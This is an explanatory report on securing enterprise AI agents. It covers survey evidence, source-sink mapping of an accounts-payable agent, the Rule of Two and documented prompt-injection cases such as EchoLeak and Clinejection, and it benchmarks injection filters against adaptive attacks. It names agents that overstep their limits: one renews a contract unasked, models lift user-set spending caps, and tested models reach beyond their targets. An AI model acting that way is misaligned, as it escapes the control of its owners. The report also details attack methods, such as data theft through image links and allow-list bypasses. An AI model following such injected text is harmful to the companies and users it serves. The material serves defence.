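A gap of 30 points is still too large to ignore, and the two groups agree on some things. In both, 43% said their organisation takes a risk-based approach to AI, and 87% reported at least one security incident of some kind in the past year. But 60% of staff reported more than one incident, compared with 36% of managers. Of those who reported a risk-based approach, 81% of managers and 41% of staff said their organisation creates policies on AI use.

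Managers may know about tools that other teams run and that an administrator or consultant would never see. Or managers may be describing what the company has written down, while staff describe what happens. EMA's Christopher Steffen favours the second explanation for his own survey, where he found the gap to be "between what's written down and what's enforced". Either way, a policy on AI use that staff haven't heard of won't change how they set up an agent.

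The answers are hard to interpret because the question covers several threats at once. Its wording is "AI-generated or AI-assisted threats", with data leakage from misused tools and prompt injection as examples, although AAPOR (2022) advises pollsters to ask about one concept at a time. A company that can investigate AI-written phishing emails but not an agent redirected by prompt injection could reasonably answer yes, so fewer than half of these organisations may be prepared for prompt injection.

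The Forum's figure of 64% for organisations that assess AI tools before deployment may be too high. About two-thirds of its respondents were executives in the ordinary sense. If their staff would have answered less positively by the same margin as the staff in Ponemon's survey, the true share is lower.

### The case for scepticism

Most of the sponsors sell a remedy for the problem their survey describes. Check Point recommends a "hybrid mesh network security architecture" and ends its report with advertisements for its own products for building one. A sponsor can get an alarming result without falsifying anything by choosing the questions, counting near misses and suspected incidents, and putting the largest number in the headline.

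In late June 2026, Economist Enterprise reported that 90% of organisations were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. Four days later, AvePoint reported that nearly nine in ten had delayed agent projects, by about six months on average, mainly because of concerns about data security and management. The two findings give different impressions of how careful companies are, but both could be true if companies hold back official projects while employees adopt tools on their own, as Enterprise DNA suggests.

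Press coverage can exaggerate the results further. Ponemon asked the 19% of respondents with no plans to adopt agentic AI for their top two reasons, and 43% of that group said their organisation lacked proper risk and security controls for it. Those who gave this reason make up about 8% of the whole sample, but Security Management reports the figure as 43% of Ponemon's respondents.

There is also evidence that practice is catching up. The Forum's rise from 37 to 64% is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the 27-point increase would be about 6 points if both samples were random. A change in who answered could explain some of the increase. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had 321 qualified respondents, and the 2026 edition had 804. The Forum also thanks the Cloud Security Alliance and other security organisations for contributing to the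 later survey, and their contacts may take more care over AI than most. This probably doesn't account for the whole increase.

Other results also suggest that companies are being cautious. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 53% of respondents let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but had a person review riskier actions, and only 13% reported fully autonomous agents. EMA found that companies had paused or discontinued 30% of their agent pilots, and security concerns were a major factor in almost half of those cases. But many of the stopped pilots still had their credentials and access to live systems, so stopping a project doesn't necessarily remove the risk.

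The sceptics are right that the vendors' percentages shouldn't be quoted as measurements of companies in general, but other surveys also found a gap. In the UK survey, three-quarters of businesses interested in AI had no practices for managing its risks, and even in the Forum's survey about a third of organisations had no process for checking AI tools. The improvement the Forum found was in assessing tools before deployment. No survey here asked the same question about restricting agents in successive years, so there is no comparable evidence of progress on restricting them.

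### What a sound measurement would need

A better survey would sample at random from a list of all businesses, such as a national register. Opt-in samples have no such list, and OPRE (2024), a brief from a US government research office, explains that researchers therefore can't properly define whom they have missed. Researchers would also need to follow up with some of the businesses that didn't reply, to find out how they differ from those that did.

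A survey with a margin of error of 3 points would need responses from about 1,070 companies that have an agent in production. If one business in ten had one, which is only a guess, the survey would need about 10,700 responses in total. That is far more than any of the commercial surveys received, but less than a tenth of the roughly 117,000 responses to the US Census Bureau's supplementary survey on AI.

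Survey questions should describe an agent by what it does, for example software in which a language model can send messages, change records or move money without a person approving each action. They should separate pilots from production and ask about one control at a time for one named agent, such as the one the company deployed most recently. They should also distinguish confirmed harm, near misses and suspicions, and ask what caused each incident, so that a phishing email isn't counted as a redirected agent. Publishing the controls reported by companies with agents in production would remove the need to estimate the gap by subtraction, and surveying the same companies a year later would show whether they had improved.

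Even good survey questions would record only what respondents believe, and EMA's results show how far belief can differ from practice. An auditor should compare the permissions that a few hundred of the agents actually have on the system with those their tasks need. At the kitchen-equipment company, that would mean checking whether the payment tool accepts an account number that isn't in the supplier's record.

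## Mapping what an agent can read and what it can do

An auditor can compare an agent's permissions with its task only if the company knows which agents it has, what they read and what they can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes source-sink analysis, a method from conventional security engineering for working this out. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. For a company, a source is anywhere an outsider can put text before the agent, and a sink is any action that does harm if an outsider controls it.

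Outside researchers reported one such attack on ChatGPT to OpenAI in 2025. The source was an email that looked like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring. The user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a process for new employees, and the email contained instructions to find an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside website, the sink. The attack worked in 50% of tests. OpenAI reports that most attacks it sees on ChatGPT have a similar aim, and that most of those it knows about fail because the model refuses. Source-sink analysis is useful for the rest because it treats a mailbox as a source whatever the emails contain, so it doesn't depend on predicting an attacker's wording.

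The assessment has five steps: find the agents, name an owner for each, list the sources, list the sinks, and trace the paths between them.

### Finding the agents and naming their owners

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, advises companies to keep an inventory of agents in pilot and in production. Each entry lists the accountable owner, the business purpose, the systems and data the agent can reach, and the actions it can take. OpenAI sells agents, so the guide assumes that a company will deploy them, but the inventory works for any supplier's agent.

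Purchasing records don't show agents that came as a new feature of an office suite or that an employee built or installed. A security team can find many of these by checking what has access. Mail and document systems usually list the outside applications that users have connected, agent platforms list the agents that employees have built, and managed laptops report their programs and browser extensions. These checks will still not detect an employee who pastes documents into a personal account at home.

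EMA's survey found that many companies haven't completed this first step, and many discontinued pilots still have working credentials. The inventory should therefore include discontinued pilots.

The owner should be someone who knows what the agent is for and has the power to switch it off. For the accounts-payable agent, that is probably the head of finance, who would have to explain a missing payment, rather than the developer who connected the mailbox. An agent bought from a supplier still needs an owner. According to OpenAI's guide, a supplier that runs the platform takes on much of the work of securing it, but the customer still decides who can start the agent, what data it can use and when it needs approval.

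The guide's invoice example shows why an agent's purpose belongs in the inventory. An invoice agent notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but renewing means entering into a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task. The company can't recognise this as a breach unless someone has written down what the agent is supposed to do.

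### Listing the sources

The list of sources should name who can write to each one, as well as the system. Anyone with the address can write to an "accounts mailbox", even though the name sounds internal. Natanzi and Tang define one class of attacker solely by control over content that a system may later retrieve, such as a web page, PDF, email, support ticket or code repository.

Outsiders may also be able to write to the company's own databases. Suppose suppliers can update their bank details through the kitchen-equipment company's website. A payment tool that takes the account number from the supplier's record would stop the faint passage in the false invoice, but it would be only as safe as the process for changing that record. RK describes a similar problem in systems where several agents work together. If one agent summarises an outsider's document and another acts on the summary, the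 outsider has influenced the second agent without writing to it directly.

Companies can easily overlook three other sources:

- **Tool descriptions.** Whoever publishes a connector writes the descriptions that go into the prompt. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, cites experiments in which a malicious description made an agent retrieve secrets through its other tools and conceal the transfer.
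- **Stored memory.** Some agents save notes from one task to the next. An outsider's text can get into a note and affect a payment weeks later, when the original email is no longer in the prompt. Matsuoka cites several experiments of this kind, but no documented destructive outbreak in a memory service that companies use.
- **Whatever starts the agent.** Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the security company Manifold found a flaw in Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome. Any other browser extension could fake the click that starts one of its built-in tasks, and so make it read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw critical for users who had let Claude act without asking.

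### Listing the sinks

The map should record the credential behind each sink, which is the account, key or token that software uses to carry out the action. The credential determines what the action can do, whatever the tool is called. If a tool for looking up suppliers logs in with an account that can also edit them, a flaw in the tool could let someone change a supplier's bank details. OpenAI's guide says that approving a connector to a familiar service does not mean approving everything the service offers, because searching tickets, changing records and sending messages outside the company carry different risks.

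Images and links are the sinks that people most often forget. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any tool that can make a web request can pass stolen information out, and so can an image or a link in the agent's answer. An image's web address can contain the stolen text, and the server at that address receives the text when the user's app loads the image. This works even if the agent has no tool for sending messages, as long as the app displays images in the agent's answers.

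A limit can also be a sink if the agent can change it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes tests at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine out of ten frontier models bypassed user-set policies and lifted their spending caps. The inventory should therefore record who can change each limit, and the agent should not be able to.

OpenAI's guide offers three measures for deciding which sinks matter most. The reachable surface is everything the agent can access or do, and everywhere it can send information. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with the controls in force. The maximum completed effect is the worst result the agent can produce before someone or something else makes an independent decision.

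For the accounts-payable agent, the maximum completed effect is every payment it can queue before the evening bank run. If a clerk has to release the run and checks it properly, the maximum effect is only a queue of unpaid requests. That approval doesn't affect a contract the agent has already shared, so the company has to assess each sink separately.

### Tracing the paths through the accounts-payable agent

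Suppose the agent now has the document store and file-sharing tool from the earlier example. It also keeps notes about suppliers, and writes a daily summary that a clerk opens in a browser. It has five sources: emails with their attachments, uploaded contracts, supplier records, tool descriptions and its own notes. It has five sinks: payments, email replies, file sharing, images in the summary and, again, the notes. That makes 25 pairs, compared with six in the earlier example. These are the paths that deserve attention first:

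| Source | Who can write there | Sink | Credential | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed invoice | Anyone with the address | Payment tool | Agent's payment account | The £4,180 goes to an attacker |
| Emailed invoice | Anyone with the address | Email reply | Accounts mailbox | An outsider receives a supplier's prices |
| Emailed invoice | Anyone with the address | Image in the daily summary | None; the clerk's browser loads it | Prices or bank details leave in the image's address |
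| Emailed invoice | Anyone with the address | Stored notes, then payment tool | Agent's storage, then its payment account | A false account number affects a later payment |
| Uploaded contract | Any supplier with a login | File sharing | Login of the employee who connected the store | A supplier receives a competitor's contract |
| Supplier record | Staff, and suppliers through the website | Payment tool | Agent's payment account | A false record redirects a payment without any injection |
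| Tool description | The connector's publisher | Any of the five | Any of the above | An update changes how the agent handles every invoice |

The path through the notes is the hardest to see because it has two stages. The false account number arrives on a Monday, and the payment goes out on a Friday, when the agent reads a genuine invoice. Someone investigating Friday's run would find nothing hostile in the email. The map shows this path only if the notes appear in both lists.

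For each path, OpenAI's guide advises finding the independent boundary that limits the effect. The path in the first row has none, because the payment tool accepts any account number the model supplies. An instruction telling the model to be careful doesn't count, since the attack works by changing what the model does. The company has to add a control outside the model, or remove the source or the sink.

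### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A company can draw up a table like this for one agent, but it may have hundreds. Two rules of thumb let it sort them more quickly.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over the data. The three can come from different connectors that are each harmless alone, or from a single one. GitHub's official connector, for example, could read reports filed by any member of the public, open private code and publish changes where an outsider could see them.

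Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts this idea, along with a similar rule from the team behind the Chromium browser. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

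An agent that needs all three must not run autonomously and needs a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta gives the example of an email assistant, which becomes acceptable if it reads only mail from trusted senders, has no real private data, or sends messages to untrusted recipients only after a person has checked them. Meta presents the rule as an addition to least privilege and warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example if users approve requests without reading them.

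The two rules give different results for a payment agent. Suppose the company removes the accounts-payable agent's email replies, file sharing, images and notes, leaving it able only to read invoices, look up suppliers and queue payments. It can then send out almost no data, only a few words in a payment reference, so the trifecta indicates little risk. Under the Rule of Two, it has all three properties because it reads outsiders' text, has access to a sensitive system and changes state by moving money. The Rule of Two gives the better answer, since the attacker uses the false invoice to steal £4,180, not data. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that his trifecta covers only data theft and that "changing state" fills the gap.

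In an addition to *New prompt injection papers*, he then objected that Meta's diagram marks an agent as safe if it reads untrusted text and can change state but has no access to private data. For example, an agent that reads customers' emails and rebooks deliveries, seeing only order numbers, has properties A and C. The Rule of Two lets it run unsupervised, and the trifecta would not flag it either, but a hostile email might still make it cancel a week's deliveries.

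Meta could reply that the delivery schedule is a sensitive system, so the agent also has property B. That reading gives the right answer, but someone first has to ask what harm the action could do. The rule therefore can't replace a list of sinks for an agent with both A and C.

Memory complicates the rule because Meta applies it to each session separately and treats a fresh context window as a new start. An agent could read outsiders' emails and save notes in one session, then read the notes and make payments in the next, and each session would seem to comply. The company can avoid this mistake by counting the notes as untrusted input.

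### EchoLeak and other documented cases

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. The source was an email, which any outsider could send. The employee didn't need to open it, because Copilot retrieved it while answering a later question. Copilot could read every email and file that the employee could, but it couldn't send email, so a list of its tools would have shown no obvious way for data to leave. The sink was an image in Copilot's answer, and loading the image sent the data to the attacker.

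Microsoft had defences at three points on this path: a filter for hostile text, a filter for links in answers, and an allow-list of addresses from which images could load. The attack got past all three. It bypassed the allow-list through a permitted Microsoft service that would fetch material from other addresses on request. A map therefore needs to show where each permitted destination can send data.

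Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and the details became public in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. The known attack was a demonstration by researchers on a product in use, although Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind and say it was "weaponized".

The clearest case with real victims came in February 2026. Cline, which makes a coding agent, used an AI bot to sort problem reports filed on its public GitHub page. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that researcher Adnan Khan publicly disclosed a flaw in this setup on 9 February. Eight days later, someone exploited it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program.

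The source was the title of a report, which anyone could write. The sink was the ability to release software to Cline's users, which relied on a token for npm, a public registry of software packages. The attacker reached it by combining prompt injection with a poisoned build cache, a store of files that later builds reuse, and with weaknesses in how Cline handled credentials. A reviewer who saw the bot only as a tool for sorting reports would probably not have traced the path as far as the npm token.

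Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says that the altered package was available for about eight hours, contained no malicious code, and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays a post from the blog grith.ai, reports about 4,000 downloads. That figure doesn't support the headline's count of machines, since automated systems also download packages and one machine can do so repeatedly. Still, the people affected received an agent they hadn't asked for, with full access to their systems.

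Prompt injection's role is less certain than the release itself. Snyk and grith.ai both trace the stolen token to the bot, but the security company Socket called the cache attack "suspected" in the title of its analysis, which is listed in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. Khan has said that the tests behind the published flaw ran on a copy of Cline's code repository.

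Attackers are also targeting payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. The source is a public web page, and the sink is any payment tool or wallet the agent can use. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. The websites are evidence of real attackers, but they do not prove that any agent paid.

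### Real victims and known losses

Matsuoka distinguishes between laboratory experiments, weaknesses in real products, and confirmed incidents. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak are both weaknesses in real products with no known victims. ShadowLeak was demonstrated against a live service and reportedly succeeded every time in repeated tests.

Most of the confirmed attacks in Matsuoka's review reached companies through software rather than through a hostile email or document. In July 2025, an attacker put an instruction to destroy local files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's coding agent, Amazon Q. The attack failed only because of a syntax error. The following month, malicious versions of Nx, a package for software developers, collected credentials from developers' computers and published them through the victims' own accounts. The malware also tried to use any coding agents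 it found on those computers to search for sensitive files. Checking incoming documents would not have helped, because the malware was already on the machine and was exploiting what the agents could do.

The known losses are therefore mainly stolen credentials, unwanted software and cleanup work. We can't use these cases to estimate how much money companies have lost to redirected agents. AvePoint's survey suggests that manipulation is common, but its count of breaches is doubtful.

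The small number of confirmed victims is weak evidence that the risk is low. In EchoLeak, the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, and Copilot's answer wouldn't have mentioned the email. In the accounts-payable example, only the bank account field in the log would show that anything was wrong. A company that discovered such a payment might not publicise it. Since nobody can yet calculate from past incidents how likely an attack is, companies should rank paths by the harm they allow.

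### What OWASP and MITRE ATLAS add

Two public lists can help a company find paths it has overlooked. The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, sets out the main types of risk. MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques attackers use against AI systems. OpenAI's guide cites the OWASP list and recommends using both ATLAS and ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary computer networks, to decide what to test.

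Neither list shows a company what its own agent can reach, but both discourage it from stopping at the first weakness it finds. Reddy and Gujral matched the stages of EchoLeak to several categories in OWASP's separate list for language models. They put the email under prompt injection, Copilot's retrieval of it under excessive agency, and the image under disclosure of sensitive information. A team that looked only for prompt injection might have examined the mailbox but not the image.

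The lists also cover failures that need no hostile text. Source-sink analysis starts with an outsider, so it would miss the invoice agent that tried to renew a subscription by itself. OpenAI's guide includes other such failures, such as an agent that repeats an action until it disrupts a service. Matsuoka reports a more serious case, in which AI models being tested on their hacking skills went beyond the systems they were supposed to attack. One of them published a software package that ran on 15 real systems. The model's instructions came from its testers, so a table of outsiders' text would have had no row for this case.

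### How a map goes wrong

A map becomes outdated when the agent changes. OpenAI's guide warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write data, and advises blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it. New tools, data, autonomy or a new place to run should also trigger a review. An annual review isn't enough, because if it takes place each January, a document store added in March would go unexamined until the next year. Many organisations in the World Economic Forum's survey assessed AI tools only once, before deployment.

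Another common mistake is to list the permissions someone granted to the agent and leave out those it inherits. Copilot could read confidential files because the employee could, and most employees can open far more than they use. In the accounts-payable table, the file-sharing tool uses the login of the employee who connected the document store. If that employee once worked on salaries and still has access to the salary folder, an uploaded contract could lead the agent to share that folder. The only reliable check is to test what the login can open on the live system, because the agent's settings don't show inherited access.

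A map may also cover only the agents the company has approved, and some companies in AvePoint's survey couldn't tell whether employees were using others. Even a company whose staff follow the rules can have an agent it doesn't know about. Developers who updated Cline during those eight hours in February also got a second agent they hadn't approved.

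## Filtering what the agent reads: how it works and what it misses

Most of the paths on the accounts-payable map begin with text that an outsider wrote. A filter tries to cut those paths before the text reaches the model. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes filtering as the most common defence against prompt injection. Suppliers and researchers often publish detection rates above 90%, but usually from tests with a fixed set of attacks. Filters do much worse when the attacker can revise the attack. Even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work at a company that processes thousands of documents a day.

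### Kinds of filter and where they run

The simplest filter is a list of patterns, such as phrases from earlier attacks. Ordinary software can compare a document with the list almost instantly and at almost no cost. David C objects to such deny-lists because an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways. Deny-lists also catch harmless text. If a supplier corrects a mistake by writing "please ignore our previous invoice", a list containing those words would flag the email.

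A classifier is a small language model trained on examples labelled hostile or harmless. It scores each text, and software blocks any text that scores above a threshold the company chooses. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) timed Meta's classifier, Prompt Guard 2, at about 31 milliseconds per document, though the median document had only 37 words. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built for Perplexity, whose browser agent reads web pages for its users. The classifier splits each page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, scores each window, and uses the highest score for the whole page. It took between 81 and 213 milliseconds per page and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages. A long contract has more windows than a one-page invoice, so it has more chances of causing a false alarm.

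A company can instead ask a general-purpose language model to judge whether a text contains an injection. Chen and colleagues found that frontier models cost between $19 and $181 per 1,000 pages. Checking 10,000 documents a day would therefore cost roughly $190 to $1,800 a day, compared with less than $2 for their classifier. Such judges are also slower. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 filters, found only one general-purpose model that answered in under half a second. At half a second per check, an agent that made a hundred tool calls and waited for a judge to check each result would take 50 seconds longer.

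Red Hat points out that a filter has to be fast, so it usually runs on a weaker model than the agent's and may miss a complex injection that still works on the agent. But a filter as capable as the agent makes every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat also asks why an attacker who can trick the agent's model couldn't trick the filter's model too.

Chen and colleagues gave fifteen models the same pages twice, once to check for injections and once to carry out a user's task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, it had flagged that injection in the separate check. A separate check can therefore catch an attack that the agent would follow, even if both use the same model. But nobody had revised these attacks to get past the check.

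Other checks run after the model, on its answer or its tool calls. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. The attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence that worked was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user received it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. That code had an easier job than most filters because the testers had planted the secrets and knew what the code should look for, whereas nobody can list in advance every account number an attacker might use.

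Tool calls may still be easier to check than documents. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) studied 461,640 entries from a public contest in which people tried to attack an email assistant. They trained classifiers on the contest's first phase and tested them on its second, using the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The classifiers scored 0.05 at predicting whether a text that had passed the defences would trigger a tool call, but 0.94 at predicting whether a tool call, once made, had the attacker's intended destination. Ready-made filters don't yet make much use of this. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, found some promise in detecting injections but "critical gaps" in protecting tool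 calls.

The accounts-payable agent receives invoices through the mailbox tool, so a filter that checks only what employees type would miss them. Buyers need to ask whether a product checks tool results. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* lists 17 products as of November 2026. Microsoft's Prompt Shields can scan tool results, but this feature is in preview and works only with supported tools. Cloudflare's product checks AI applications' traffic at the network edge, and an invoice fetched from a mailbox might not pass through there.

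The filter should also check the version of the text that the agent will receive. Chen and colleagues converted each web page into three text formats and found that 18% of the attacks one model, GPT-OSS 20B, detected were caught in only one format. A filter that examined an image of the false invoice could easily miss the faint passage that the extraction tool passes to the agent.

### Why most alerts are false

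Suppose a company's agents read 10,000 documents a day and one of them is hostile. A filter catches 95% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day it flags 9,999 × 0.01, or about 100, harmless documents, and on average 0.95 hostile ones. The share of alerts that are real is

0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) = 0.94%,

or about one in 106.

If each alert takes a clerk five minutes to check, checking them all takes more than eight hours a day. The clerk also needs to see the extracted text, because the faint passage isn't visible on the page. If the company blocks flagged documents without checking them, about 100 legitimate invoices, contracts and emails go unanswered every day.

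A better detection rate hardly helps. Even if the filter caught every attack, only one alert in 101 would be real. Reducing the share of harmless content it wrongly flags from 1% to 0.1% helps much more, making about one alert in 12 real.

Perplexity's experience suggests that the problem occurs in practice. Chen and colleagues collected 1.09 million different pages that the company's live classifier had flagged or that matched one of 25 patterns. They had three frontier models vote twice on each page, and counted a page as an injection if it received at least four of the six votes. Only 5.3% did. The collection included a sample of pages that matched a pattern but weren't flagged, so this figure doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy. But the classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages, so even if all the confirmed injections were among them, about nine in ten of its alerts were false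 by this test.

A company can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the filter will then miss more attacks. Prompt Guard 2 was tested on the documents in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, which included injections that wait for a trigger before taking effect. It caught 52.7% of attacks at the threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless documents. To catch all of them, it would have had to flag 46% of the harmless documents, or about 4,600 a day in the example.

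Training a filter on harmless texts that resemble attacks can work better than moving its threshold. Hashmi and colleagues trained a classifier on two collections of injection data and tested it on texts from NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts containing words that often appear in attacks. It wrongly flagged 65% of the test texts. When they added other NotInject texts to the training data, this fell to 0.6%, and the classifier lost little of its ability to detect attacks. A company whose suppliers often write about cancelled orders and corrected invoices would want a filter trained, or at least tested, on that kind of email.

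### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

A filter that stops 95% of attacks lets one in twenty through. If an attacker makes 20 tries and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64,

or 64%. With a filter that catches 99%, it is still 18%.

An injection that passes the filter succeeds only if the model follows it. If the model follows one in ten of the injections it receives, each try has a 0.5% chance of success, and 20 tries have about a 10% chance.

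Real tries aren't independent. Sending the same document to the same filter 20 times will usually produce the same result each time, which helps the defender. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack, meaning one revised in response to the defence it faces.

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment that can be compared with the formula. They gave 1,024 tasks to an agent based on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, using web pages containing injections, most of which came from real websites. Their classifier checked each page first and substituted a notice for any page it flagged. It blocked 94.5% of the original injections. An automated attacker then had up to 64 tries at each task, and revised the injection after each failure using information about what the agent had done.

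If tries were independent, an attacker would have a 36% chance of getting past this filter at least once in eight tries. The attacker actually achieved its whole goal in 60% of tasks within eight tries. Within 64 tries, it succeeded in 84% of tasks, below the predicted 97%, because no version of the attack worked on some tasks. Assuming independence therefore underestimated the attacker's success early on, when the company would have had the least warning, and overestimated it later.

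An outsider emailing invoices would learn less from each failure than this attacker did, perhaps only whether the money arrived. But some filters are free to download, and anyone can buy access to many of the others. An attacker can practise on a private copy and send the company only the invoice that got through.

### *The Attacker Moves Second*

The broadest test of adaptive attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; presented at USENIX Security 2026). The 14 researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, attacked twelve published defences. Four of the defences were filters, three added wording to the prompt, three trained the model to resist, and two used a hidden test to check whether outside text had changed the model's behaviour. Most targeted prompt injection, but two targeted jailbreaks.

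The researchers used four kinds of attacker. Each repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and revised the most promising ones. The first used the model's internal calculations to choose changes to its attacks. The second was a language model trained with rewards for successful attacks. The third kept a pool of attempts and had a language model rewrite the best ones. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people who competed to break the defences for $20,000 in prizes.

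The filters faced the rewriting attacker and the human competitors. The rewriting attacker could make up to 800 tries per scenario, and received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each one. The scenarios came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office tasks such as handling email and booking travel. These are the results for an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

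| Filter | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Google's Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

The median includes only scenarios where the attack eventually succeeded, and the Protect AI results leave out some attacks that could not work with that filter in place.

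PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without a filter. Prompt Guard interfered little with ordinary tasks but also gave little protection. Using a more resistant model helped somewhat. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a filter, 75% with Prompt Guard and 49% with PIGuard.

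For most of the twelve defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. The rate for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues attribute the gap to how developers test defences. Developers often reuse a published list of attacks that worked on earlier models, and a defence can learn to stop those without stopping new ones.

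Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated rewriting attacker attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the automated attacker succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the automated attacker had a single run.

Checking tool calls with a model did not solve the problem either. MELON, one of the twelve defences, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If both runs produce the same tool call, outside text probably caused it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack never succeeded against MELON, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 89% of scenarios. MELON also requires extra model runs for every task.

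A second filter is likely to miss the same attacks as the first, such as instructions written like an ordinary office note. The combined miss rate is therefore likely to be higher than the 0.25% expected from two independent filters that each miss 5% of attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks still succeeded against combinations of filters. Two filters also produce more false alarms than one.

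The main objection to the study is that its attacker was unusually well informed and had plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues reply that security testing should assume an attacker who knows how the defence works, because a defence that relies on secrecy or on attackers having limited computing power won't last. That assumption is sound for judging whether a filter can be a company's only protection, but the results don't show how often a typical criminal would get through. The 2025 models tested are also no longer the strongest available.

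### Tests of commercial filters in 2026

Suppliers still advertise results from fixed attacks. F5 (2026) announced that its AI Guardrails filter blocked 19,356 of 19,679 hostile inputs (98.36%) in tests by SecureIQLab, including 99.33% of prompt injections. The announcement does not give a false-alarm rate, which matters because a filter that blocked every document would score 100%. SecureIQLab's programme for testing AI firewalls includes eight false-alarm scenarios and 24 attack scenarios, so a customer can ask F5 for the false-alarm results.

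Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, measured both kinds of error in four commercial products. They work for the company that makes DKnownAI Guard, the product that came first. Waibl and colleagues do not sell a filter. The table also includes two frontier models that Chen and colleagues used to judge HTML web pages, with detection rates calculated from their published accuracy figures.

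| Filter | Tested by | Attacks caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | Li and colleagues | 96.5% | 9.6% |
| Lakera Guard | Li and colleagues | 95.3% | 12.7% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | Li and colleagues | 87.2% | 10.2% |
| Azure Content Safety | Li and colleagues | 83.9% | 14.5% |
| Lakera Guard | Waibl and colleagues | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| PIGuard | Waibl and colleagues | 92.1% | 0.3% |
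| GPT-6 Astra as judge | Chen and colleagues | About 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | Chen and colleagues | About 80% | 4.0% |

The two tests of Lakera Guard agree closely, which makes its detection rate of about 95% for fixed attacks believable. The false-alarm rates in Li and colleagues' test are probably higher than a company would see with ordinary documents, because the 166 harmless items came from collections of attacks and human reviewers had judged them harmless. With so few items, differences of a few percentage points between products mean little. The test also mixed prompt injection with requests for hateful or violent material, which an invoice agent rarely receives.

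PIGuard nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks completed in Nasr and colleagues' test, even though its rate of 30 false alarms per 10,000 documents makes it look like the best choice in the table. A filter's false-alarm rate can vary greatly between kinds of text, so a rate measured on short prompts may be a poor guide to how the filter handles invoices or calendar entries.

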